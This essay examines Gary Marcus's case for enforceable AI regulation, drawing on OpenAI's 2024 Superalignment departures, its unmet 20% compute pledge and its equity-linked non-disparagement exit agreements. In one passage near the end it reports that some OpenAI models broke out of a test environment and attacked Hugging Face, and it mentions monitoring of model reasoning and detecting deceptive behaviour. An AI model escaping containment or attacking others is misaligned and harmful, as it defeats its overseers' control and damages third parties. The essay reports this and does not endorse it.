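# Gary Marcus on OpenAI's 2024 safety departures and voluntary AI commitments

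## The departures of May 2024 and the argument Marcus drew from them

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. In May 2024 the two leaders of its Superalignment team, which researched how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, resigned within hours of each other. The company dissolved the team, and a journalist revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited these events as evidence that any AI company's safety promises protect nobody unless someone outside the company can enforce them, so governments have to write rules.

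Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University and the founder of a machine-learning company that Uber bought. He is best known for criticizing large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, as unreliable and oversold. On 16 May 2023, almost exactly a year before the departures, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee beside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

Altman and Marcus wanted much the same thing. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman proposed a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with safety tests and independent audits. Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and for a monitoring agency that could recall products. Only IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, did not want a new agency.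 Marcus later wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that he had found far more agreement between the parties on regulation than he expected.

Marcus disagreed with Altman about trust. He told the senators that the big companies' plan came down to "Trust us", that the sums at stake were enormous, and that missions drift. He used OpenAI as his example. It had started out promising to benefit humanity without any need for a financial return, and seven years later, he said, it was largely beholden to Microsoft. He had therefore already outlined his 2024 argument, and the departures gave him new evidence for it.

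### Timeline

- 5 July 2023: In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company announced the new team under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. It gave them four years to solve the problem and pledged 20% of the compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips) that it had secured by then.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's support, dismissed Altman. He was back within days, and Sutskever apologised for his part.
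- 14 May 2024: OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving. Leike posted that he too had resigned a few hours later, on Tuesday night in the United States, as Business Insider's *Sam Altman gracefully thanked his OpenAI cofounder who quit* (2024) recorded. In Europe it was already 15 May.
- 17 May 2024: Leike explained himself in a thread on X, accusing the company of putting products ahead of safety. News of the team's end came the same day, in Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). OpenAI said that it was moving the work into its other research teams and had begun to do so weeks earlier.
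- 17 May 2024: Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, published the first report on the exit agreements. The forum chronicle *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* preserves her first posts about them and Altman's reply of the following day.
- 21 May 2024: Fortune (2024) reported, from half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised compute.

Some accounts date Leike's resignation to 17 May. A story published that day, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), reported the resignation and the explanation together, and a reader could easily take them for one event. The distinction matters because Marcus published his first interpretation of the departures in the three days between the two, before Leike had given any reasons.

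### What makes a commitment binding

A commitment is binding when someone outside the company can enforce it. For example, a court can order the company to keep it, or a regulator can fine the company or withdraw its licence. Making a promise publicly or sincerely does not make it binding.

OpenAI's compute pledge was the weakest kind of commitment, a promise the company made on its own. Publishing it on the company's website gave readers no right to the chips. OpenAI could reinterpret or drop the pledge, though it would lose some reputation and perhaps some staff.

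A pledge to a government looks firmer because the government may track whether it is kept. OpenAI and other developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, days after the departures. No law or contract obliged the companies to make these commitments or keep them. The practice continues. *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (Olson, 2026) described Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI as volunteering to give US officials early access to new models for national security tests. A government can protest if a company breaks such a promise, or threaten to legislate. *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024), which the campaign group Center for AI Policy published two weeks before the departures, complained that nobody in the US government had the power to stop a company from releasing an unsafe model.

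The promises at issue in May 2024 were not equally enforceable. OpenAI's exit agreements were contracts, so the company could at least try to go to court if a former employee broke a promise to keep quiet. The employee had no comparable way to enforce the company's promise of compute.

A statute applies even to companies that never agreed to it, and it can carry penalties large enough to change their decisions. A licensing law is a severe example. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by revoking its licence, and Altman agreed that this should clearly be among the agency's powers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript.

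### How Marcus built the case

Marcus published *Chaos and tension at OpenAI* (2024) on 15 May. He suspected that the company's attitude to safety was behind the departures, and doubted the popular theory that Sutskever had seen some frightening new algorithm. He noted that four important people had left since January and wrote that "People don't leave companies with $86 billion valuations for nothing." He wondered whether commercial work was crowding out safety and said that his friends in Washington should look into it.

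The suspicion was reasonable, and two days later Leike's thread confirmed it in his own case. Sutskever's case is less clear. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, reported that in his parting statement he said he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). Departing founders tend to be polite, so the statement doesn't settle much. But Sutskever also had a more obvious reason to leave, since he had helped to fire a chief executive who then came back. Marcus also made the departures look closer together than they were. In a post on X that Hetzner reproduced, he described all four people as leaving within about a week, although William Saunders had resigned in February and Daniel Kokotajlo in April.

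Like Marcus, a writer in Lawfare thought the best explanation for the end of the team was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously.

By late May Marcus had Leike's thread, Piper's reporting and the Fortune story to draw on. *What should we learn from OpenAI’s mistakes and broken promises?* lists nine complaints against the company. Several concern conduct rather than promises: a synthetic voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's after she had refused to take part, training on copyrighted work without consent, and an evasive interview by the chief technology officer. Others concern commitments that OpenAI or Altman had made. The company called itself open. Altman said in 2016 that he was planning a way for people around the world to elect representatives to a governance board, but no such board appeared. OpenAI told the tax authorities that it pursued its mission unconstrained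 by financial return, while owing Microsoft almost half of any profits.

Only the compute pledge on that list is a specific, measurable safety promise, and Marcus paraphrased it loosely as 20% of the company's "efforts". The other items may reveal something about OpenAI's character, but listing all nine together makes the record of broken safety promises look longer than it is.

Marcus took the list as a warning against believing OpenAI too readily and, more broadly, against assuming that rich and successful people deserve trust. The lesson he called most important came from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had sat on the board that dismissed Altman. That same day they had published an article in *The Economist* arguing that AI firms cannot be left to govern themselves. They had tried and failed to govern OpenAI from within, and Marcus used their argument to extend his criticism of OpenAI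 to all AI companies.

Toner explained the mechanism in her Senate testimony that September. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) describes companies that need billions of dollars for chips and data centres, compete fiercely for the same few researchers, and have no agreed way of measuring how dangerous a model is. Such a firm has a strong reason to move fast and no clear standard for when it has tested enough. So in some companies, she said, the launch date determines how much safety work gets done, when it should depend on that work. She did not attribute this to bad faith, and thought it applied even to firms "trying hard to do the right thing". Her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

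OpenAI's was the only boardroom she knew first-hand; for the rest of the industry she relied on years of contact with its researchers and executives. She also had a stake in how people remembered the November dispute. But the mechanism she described follows from the cost of building the systems and the lack of a standard to judge by, so it does not depend on anyone's account of that dispute.

On 3 August Marcus criticised Altman himself in a column for the *Guardian*. According to *Sam Altman and generative AI can't be trusted, says leading expert* (Lee, 2024), Marcus charged that Altman had repeatedly misled the public about his financial stake in OpenAI, and that there was reason to doubt he meant his calls for regulation. At the 2023 hearing, Altman had told Senator John Kennedy that he had no equity in the company. This was literally true, but he owned part of Y Combinator, the start-up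 investor he used to run, which in turn owned part of OpenAI. Altman's candour about his money is a different matter from OpenAI's safety record, but it bears on the argument because senators had been treating him as a guide to how they should regulate his own industry.

Later that month Marcus published an interview with Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI on the alignment team and its successor, the Superalignment team. According to Marcus in *Scoop*, Saunders worried less about existing models than about who would decide whether to release a dangerous one. No law prevented the head of a company from releasing it over the objections of lawyers, engineers and perhaps the board. Marcus compared this to Meta, where the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had needed nobody's permission to release the Llama models openly. Saunders wanted outside bodies to have a strong say in such decisions.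 He said he had left because he no longer believed OpenAI would honour its safety commitments, and he saw its new opposition to SB 1047, a California safety bill, as part of the same pattern.

Saunders was one of three former employees Marcus had spoken with that summer, mostly off the record. Marcus wrote that all three described broken promises. People who quit in disappointment are not a fair sample of a company's staff, and readers cannot check what the other two said. But Saunders gave his account under his own name, and he had worked in the part of the company that the promises concerned. Marcus concluded from their conversation that self-regulation, in which firms set and police their own safety rules, was never going to work with companies "accountable to nothing".

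Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley* came out on 17 September 2024, the day of Toner's testimony. In the chapter that Fortune excerpted as *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024), he extended the charge to promises of every kind, including Elon Musk's announcement that a fleet of robotaxis would arrive in 2020. He argues that the technology business rewards people for promising and rarely penalises them for failing to deliver. He has a point, but he tends to treat failed forecasts the same as commitments that a company could have kept and didn't.

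In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview about the book, Marcus gave a better example by comparing two Microsoft chatbots. In 2016 the company withdrew Tay within about twelve hours, after users got it to produce Nazi slogans. In 2023 its new chatbot, Sydney, told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should get a divorce. Microsoft added some restrictions and kept it running. Marcus attributed the difference to money, since ChatGPT had by then shown how much a chatbot might earn. The incidents were seven years apart and not equally bad, but the comparison at least provides evidence from a company other than OpenAI, which step three of his argument badly needs.

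### The argument in steps

Put together, the texts of 2024 give an argument of four steps:

1. OpenAI made promises about safety and broke them.
2. Nothing outside the company compelled it to keep them.
3. Other AI companies face the same commercial pressures, so their promises are no more dependable.
4. Therefore the public needs rules that someone outside the companies can enforce.

Step one rests mostly on the compute pledge and on what former employees said. Step two is nearly right, but it overlooks the law on nonprofits. OpenAI was legally a nonprofit with a duty to its stated mission, and the campaign group Public Citizen had written to California's attorney general about whether the company was still honouring it. Marcus told Hendrix there was a lot of reason to think it was not. The attorney general therefore had some power over OpenAI, though it was slow and indirect and did not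 extend to a particular promise about chips.

Step three is more about incentives than conduct. Toner explained why any laboratory would feel pressure to cut corners, but did not show that every laboratory gives in to it. The conclusion also assumes that an outside enforcer would do better than the companies.

Marcus himself has doubts about that assumption. In his late-May post he wrote that most governments lack the expertise and that lobbying is entrenched. He considered regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the body meant to regulate it, the default outcome. He had a recent example in the Secretary of Homeland Security, who had personally courted Altman for a new AI safety board when most of the complaints on Marcus's list were already public. His remedy was to give independent scientists a real voice in the process. He had asked for this at the 2023 hearing too, where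 he wanted them to examine systems before release. He did not explain how they would stay independent of an industry that employs so many of their colleagues. He also looked to citizens to press for change. He still wanted a dedicated federal agency, because Congress moves too slowly to judge each new model, but he told Hendrix that he did not expect Congress to create one soon.

Marcus also did not think AGI was close. At the hearing he said it was perhaps fifty years away, and in the book excerpt he wrote of years or decades. Saunders found it at least somewhat plausible within a few years, but the two agreed on the need for outside control. Marcus thought the pressing reasons to regulate were harms already under way, such as disinformation, deepfakes and discrimination in hiring. He regarded talk of imminent doom as a way for companies to look powerful while neglecting those harms. The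 Superalignment team existed to deal with the same distant danger that he thought companies were exaggerating, but his argument did not require him to share the team's fears. He needed only to show that OpenAI had called the problem urgent, promised resources for it, and then withheld them.

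## The pledge of computing power and the end of the Superalignment team

Whether OpenAI broke the compute pledge depends on the pledge's exact wording. OpenAI stated it twice in its July 2023 announcement. In the opening paragraph, the company said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". It later said it would spend that compute over the next four years on "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which means getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to do what humans intend. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute.

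OpenAI promised a fixed amount of computing power, a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, regardless of what it bought later. The amount is slightly uncertain because "secured" could include chips contracted for later delivery. Marcus's looser word, "efforts", would also cover staff, money and management attention, which OpenAI had not promised, and a fifth of a company's efforts grows as the company does. Many others also left out the July 2023 cutoff, including Fortune's headline writers and the senators who later questioned the company.

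It was still a large promise. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that 20% of compute "is not a small amount".

### What the team received

Leike's thread of 17 May 2024 was milder about compute than the press coverage that followed. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* quotes him as writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He did not mention the 20%. His larger complaint was that OpenAI had the wrong priorities. He thought it should spend much more of its capacity preparing for the next generations of models, and he wanted work on security, monitoring and effects on society as well as alignment. He had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Morris,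 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*), so more compute alone might not have kept him.

Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team's regular compute budget was far below 20%, according to half a dozen sources. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but the sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas.

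All the sources were anonymous, and members of a disbanded team have reason to feel aggrieved. But they had a good reason to hide their names, since they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity (a stake in the company they had already earned). They also named the executives responsible, which gave OpenAI a specific claim to deny. Neither the company nor the two executives answered Kahn's questions.

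Five sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, but one objected that it had troubled the team from the beginning. The accounts could both be true, but they suggest different explanations. The first suggests office politics, because the team lost its protector when Sutskever did not return to work after November, and nobody else on the team had the standing to win an argument over chips. If the shortage began in July, OpenAI was neglecting the pledge from the time it announced it.

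In April 2026 the *New Yorker* reported that four people who worked on or closely with the Superalignment team put its resources at between one and two per cent of "the company's compute", in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #16*. Tech Brew summarised the finding as OpenAI promising the team a fifth of its computing power and giving it around 1% to 2%. But the pledge was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the two percentages are shares of different totals and don't show that OpenAI delivered a tenth of what it owed.

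One researcher also told the magazine that most of the team's compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this. When Leike complained to Murati, the magazine reported, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said that, it is more damaging than the percentage, because it means an executive who helped to allocate the chips did not regard the pledge as a target. Leike, who spoke to the magazine on the record, may be the source of this account, and he joined a competitor, Anthropic, soon after he left OpenAI. He also called the team "a pretty effective retention tool", so in his view OpenAI benefited from the announcement whether or not it delivered the chips.

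### A worked example

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Call all the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 100 units. It then owes 20 units by July 2027. Here are two ways of paying:

| Year ending | Even schedule | Running total | Back-loaded schedule | Running total |
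|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| July 2025 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| July 2026 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| July 2027 | 5 | 20 | 17 | 20 |

Both schedules deliver 20 units, so either would fulfill the literal promise. But the Superalignment team lasted only about ten and a half months, in which it would have received a little over 4 units on the even schedule and less than 1 on the back-loaded one. The back-loaded schedule would deliver 17 units in the fourth year, long after the team had gone. OpenAI could still say it had kept its word, since it had always expected other teams to contribute.

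OpenAI never told the Superalignment team that it planned to provide most of the compute late in the project. There is a reasonable case for such a schedule, since OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a person, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it at scale. But that schedule wouldn't explain why executives kept refusing requests from people with experiments ready to run.

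Delivering the promised compute late is also easier. Suppose OpenAI's compute use had grown to 1,000 units a year by the fourth year. It could then hand over all 17 units by giving up 1.7% of that year's compute. In 2023, when chips were scarce, giving up 5 units would have been a serious sacrifice.

If OpenAI had spread its 100 units evenly over the four years, it would have used 25 in the first, and the *New Yorker* figure of 1% to 2% would have given the team between a quarter and half a unit. For the team to get 5 units from a 2% share, the company would have had to use 250 that year, two and a half times its whole July 2023 stock. Even the single unit of the back-loaded schedule would have required at least 50. So unless OpenAI's compute expanded very quickly, the team was probably behind on both schedules. It is unknown how much alignment research other teams were doing with their own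 compute.

Outsiders can't be certain whether OpenAI kept the pledge, because it has not published the number that the 100 units stand for, what it allocated in any year, or which projects it counts. As of December 2026, the four-year period also has about seven months left. OpenAI very likely failed the team it had announced, but nobody can yet show that it broke the pledge as written. This weakens Marcus's claim that OpenAI broke its promises, but supports his claim that outsiders could not hold the company to them.

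### OpenAI's answers

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on 18 May 2024, the day after his thread. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* printed the full statement. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of AGI, called for international governance before such calls were popular, and put a great deal of work into releasing GPT-4 safely. They accepted that safety work would have to keep pace with each new model, and pointed to the Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities, adopted in 2023. They said they did not yet know when future systems would meet their safety bar for release, and that it was fine if this caused delays.

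Altman and Brockman promised to keep studying safety over "different timescales". But they emphasized rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, because they saw "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and thought experience with real systems could help guide them. This is a serious position that many engineers would share, but it did not address Leike's complaint about chips. They did not mention the 20% pledge or the team that OpenAI had just dissolved.

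Ten days later the board set up a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior technical staff joined them, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science, and the company said it would consult outside experts. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. The company would then publish an update on the recommendations it adopted.

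Morris pointed out that Altman would help oversee safety just after a departing safety leader had criticised the company he ran. Every committee member was a director or an employee, and at first the committee could only make recommendations. In a September 2024 update on its safety practices, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by the director Zico Kolter, with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were dealt with. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware later included the power to require safeguards or stop a release in their terms for letting the company reorganise in October 2025. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain still doubted that part-time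 directors with no known staff of their own could supervise the company properly. OpenAI did not make checking the compute pledge part of the committee's original duties.

Five U.S. senators asked about the pledge in a letter to Altman on 22 July 2024, which also covered staff contracts and security. They asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety", what steps it was taking if so, and what the real percentage was if not. The questions were good, but the senators left out the pledge's words "secured to date" and widened its scope from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general, which gave OpenAI an easier promise to defend than the one it had made.

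Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI was keeping its commitment to give at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years. He wrote that the company had always meant this to cover safety work across the business, rather than reserving it for one team. NDTV (2024) reported the letter together with a post Altman made the next day, in which he described the commitment as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company". Kwon did not say how much OpenAI had allocated so far.

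One critic called this answer gaslighting. He argued that OpenAI had announced the compute and the team in the same sentence, and that as far as he knew, everyone, including people inside the company, had understood the compute to be for the team. After going back to a fuller sentence further down the announcement, he accepted that OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, which left room for other teams. He still maintained that day-to-day safety work on existing products fell outside the promise, and that OpenAI had violated the promise's spirit by refusing the team compute without even telling it when more would come.

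His corrected reading fits the text best. Kwon was right that OpenAI had not reserved the whole 20% for one team. But in 2023 the company had said that the new team's work was "in addition to" its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. If all these efforts count towards the 20%, OpenAI can meet much of the pledge with work it was already doing or would have to do anyway to sell a usable product. The researchers who joined in 2023 to work on superintelligence had good reason to expect that OpenAI would not meet the pledge this way.

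### What the exits say about the reorganisation

When Sutskever left, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. His statement is the best evidence against reading both resignations as a protest about safety, but it is not very good evidence. Kahn's sources said he had had no access to the team's work since November 2023, so he was badly placed to vouch for how the company treated it in 2024. Then in May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he said he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board that Altman displayed a "consistent pattern of lying".

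He had reached that view before the board dismissed Altman. Perhaps he changed his mind in the following six months, or trusted his colleagues more than their chief executive. The testimony doesn't prove that he left over safety either. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that OpenAI won the case, but Musk had sued over the company's charitable mission, so the verdict did not settle whether the Superalignment team received the computing power it was promised.

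Leike is the better witness. He ran the team until the end, he gave reasons that lost him his employer's goodwill, and five of Kahn's sources supported what he said about compute. But he had also lost an argument about priorities, and the winners might have been right. Axios thought the departures were at least as likely to be "the last gasp of dissent" over OpenAI's strategy of speed as signs of a wider split.

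The best defence of dissolving the team is that alignment research goes better when it is done alongside model development. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a version of this argument in *An Alien Mind*, writing that concrete progress on alignment has usually been tied to general progress in AI. His examples are training models on human ratings of their answers and monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which became possible only once reasoning models existed. On this view, a separate team working on the long-term problem risks studying the wrong systems.

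An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon made a more practical defence in 2026, which Zvi quoted. Roon wrote that the alignment team still existed and was among the company's largest and "most compute rich" research programmes. He said that teams usually dissolved because of the people in them, and that the work continued. As a member of the team he is well placed to know, but he gave no figures. Zvi agreed that OpenAI does useful alignment research, but thought most of it concerned present and near-future models and doubted that this work would be enough for systems smarter than people. Roon had already said that the original team worked on much the same things, such as detecting deceptive behaviour.

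Even if Pachocki and roon are right about how to organise the research, that doesn't excuse what happened in the team's ten months. If alignment research depends on access to the most advanced systems, leaving the alignment researchers on the oldest chips was a bad way to do it.

OpenAI later closed two more teams, AGI readiness and mission alignment. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the AGI readiness team in 2024, testified in the Musk case that its job was to think about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, with particular concern about a few companies controlling too much of the technology, according to Piedmont Exedra. Neither team was a large technical programme like Superalignment, so their closure is little evidence about compute, and each may have had its own causes. But after three closures, it is harder to see the end of the Superalignment team as an isolated improvement to OpenAI's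 structure.

Spreading the work across many teams also makes it much harder for any one researcher to tell whether the total computing power it gets is anywhere near the promised 20%. A separate team has a leader who knows its budget and can complain when it falls short, as Leike did first to Murati and then to the public.

### The missing figure

OpenAI does not appear to have published, in 2025 or 2026, the share of its compute that goes to safety. The closest figure is an estimate in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored (inference means running a model rather than training it). OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after some of its models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

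The matching number is a coincidence. If OpenAI monitors runs that use 50 units, the monitoring uses about 10 more, but this doesn't show what share of the company's total compute those 60 units are. Monitoring is also largely an ongoing requirement of using dangerous models, whereas the 2023 pledge was for solving a research problem. Under Kwon's broad reading, OpenAI could perhaps count monitoring toward the pledge anyway.

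Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the company invests heavily in alignment, but again gave no figure. He also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His account implies that alignment research still needs the computing power OpenAI pledged to the Superalignment team, which was supposed to solve the core technical problems by July 2027.

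Outsiders now have somewhat better access. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. Their work could reveal a good deal about the quality of OpenAI's safety work, but it is not an audit of the pledge. The attorneys general also required OpenAI to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, which would be a natural place for the 20% figure. Not For Private Gain listed eight topics it wanted in the first report, including the money and staff behind the Safety and Security Committee, but did not ask for that figure. To show whether it kept the pledge, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much of it each alignment project has used since.

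## The exit agreements and employees' freedom to criticise

Most of what outsiders know about the compute pledge came from people who had worked at OpenAI. In the spring of 2024, the company was making departing employees choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise it. Kelsey Piper revealed this in two reports for Vox. On 17 May she described the exit agreement, and on 22 May she used hundreds of pages of leaked documents to show how OpenAI got people to sign it.

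### How the agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "units", a form of equity that vested over time. People in the technology business usually treat vested equity like last month's salary, but OpenAI's paperwork made it conditional:

1. The incorporation documents of the company that held the staff's equity contained a clause cancelling a leaver's vested units unless he or she signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is a promise not to sue, and is common when people leave a job.
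2. OpenAI repeated the condition in the termination letter. Leavers had to sign "within 60 days in order to retain such Units".
3. The document they then received went well beyond a promise not to sue. As Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported, it barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed.
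4. In practice they had less than 60 days. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the documents expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week to go through them, OpenAI pushed back, and it warned another that not signing "could impact your equity".
5. One former employee refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then switched to a different threat, that he would not be able to sell his units.

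The last threat could be almost as costly as cancellation. Staff of a private company can usually sell their equity only when the company arranges a sale, called a tender offer. OpenAI's incorporation documents gave it complete discretion over who could take part, so it could leave former employees with units worth millions on paper that they could not sell. It could also reduce a dismissed employee's holdings to zero.

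Most people signed the exit agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by not signing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

It is doubtful that the agreements would have held up in court. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned, though it could have replied that its documents had always made the units conditional on a release. The National Labor Relations Board had also ruled in 2023 that employers could not offer many ordinary workers severance terms with broad bans on disparagement. A California employment lawyer, quoted by Business Insider, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". But former employees would have had to risk a fortune to challenge the agreements, so the threat discouraged criticism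 whether or not it was lawful.

### What Altman and Kwon knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the company's spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on X on 18 May. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for doing so, and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

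Four days later Piper published the documents. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, which contained the clauses on cancelling equity, on 10 April 2023. Kwon had signed a termination letter that stated the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know.

Altman's signatures on the incorporation papers don't prove he knew that OpenAI was using equity to silence people who left. A signature makes a person responsible for a document, but chief executives sign long legal papers that others drafted, and they often rely on a lawyer's summary. A careful reader of the papers would have learned that OpenAI could cancel a leaver's equity or block its sale, but Piper reported no clause in them about criticising the company. The lifelong ban on criticism was in a separate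 agreement, which Lightcap signed.

Altman's apology, however, was mainly about the equity condition, which was in the papers he had signed. The evidence against Kwon is stronger, because his letter stated the condition in one plain sentence. He may have signed it as a standard form, but it is hard to believe that a senior executive could read it and miss the point. If both men were telling the truth, OpenAI's leaders had spent years threatening their employees' equity without noticing. That would clear them of lying, but it would weaken the company's case that the public should trust its internal controls.

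### How OpenAI backed down

On 23 May, six days after the first Vox story, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. According to the message, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company was also dropping the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and releasing former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

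Piper called this a huge step forward from Altman's apology, but pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to stop excluding its critics from share sales. Altman wrote on 1 August that in May the company had also voided its right to cancel vested equity.

In his *Guardian* column that month, Marcus credited the retreat to an open letter from AI company insiders, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But the letter appeared on 4 June, after OpenAI had released most of its former staff. Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, gave that date for the *New York Times* report about it in their own letter to Altman. The credit belongs to Kokotajlo, the people who leaked the documents, Piper, and OpenAI's own employees, who were furious.

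The mistake matters a little, because the letter was mostly about a problem that OpenAI had not fixed. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed it, some anonymously, and complained about confidentiality agreements. VentureBeat printed the full text. The signatories wanted companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover risk, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for giving few details of the dangers they had seen. The criticism is fair, although people bound by confidentiality agreements can't easily supply details.

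### Why silence matters to Marcus's argument

Marcus's claim that OpenAI broke its promises relies heavily on insiders' accounts. Without Leike's thread and the sources who spoke to Fortune, nobody outside the company would have known that the Superalignment team was short of chips. Fortune published those sources' accounts two days before OpenAI lifted its threat to former employees' vested equity. If the exit agreements had prevented such criticism, as they were designed to, OpenAI's pledge to the team would probably still look like a success.

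The agreements were also far easier to enforce than the compute pledge, because OpenAI's documents let it take away millions of dollars without first going to court. But a state can sometimes use existing law against a company that misleads the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, accuses OpenAI of giving false assurances about how securely it tested and monitored its models. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, even an investigator with legal powers can badly need an insider who is willing to talk.

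The best evidence against Marcus here is how fast OpenAI changed course. It took less than a week to drop a policy that had existed since 2019, and no new law or court ruling forced it to. Voluntary reform can happen when the press and staff push for it.

I would be cautious about generalising from this case, though.

Every OpenAI employee with equity had money at stake in the exit terms, so the whole staff had a reason to be angry. The compute pledge affected one small team, and journalists and senators have asked about it for more than two years without getting a figure. Even the exit terms became public only after five years, and only because someone was willing to risk nearly $2 million.

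### What the law protects

A former employee whom OpenAI released from a non-disparagement agreement in 2024 could call the company reckless, but the release did not free them to publish its confidential information. They might therefore have to leave out much of the evidence for their opinions, since a team's compute allocation, safety test results and executives' internal messages could all be confidential.

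OpenAI's code of conduct required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and channels for whistleblowers. In a July 2024 letter to Altman, five U.S. senators asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself.

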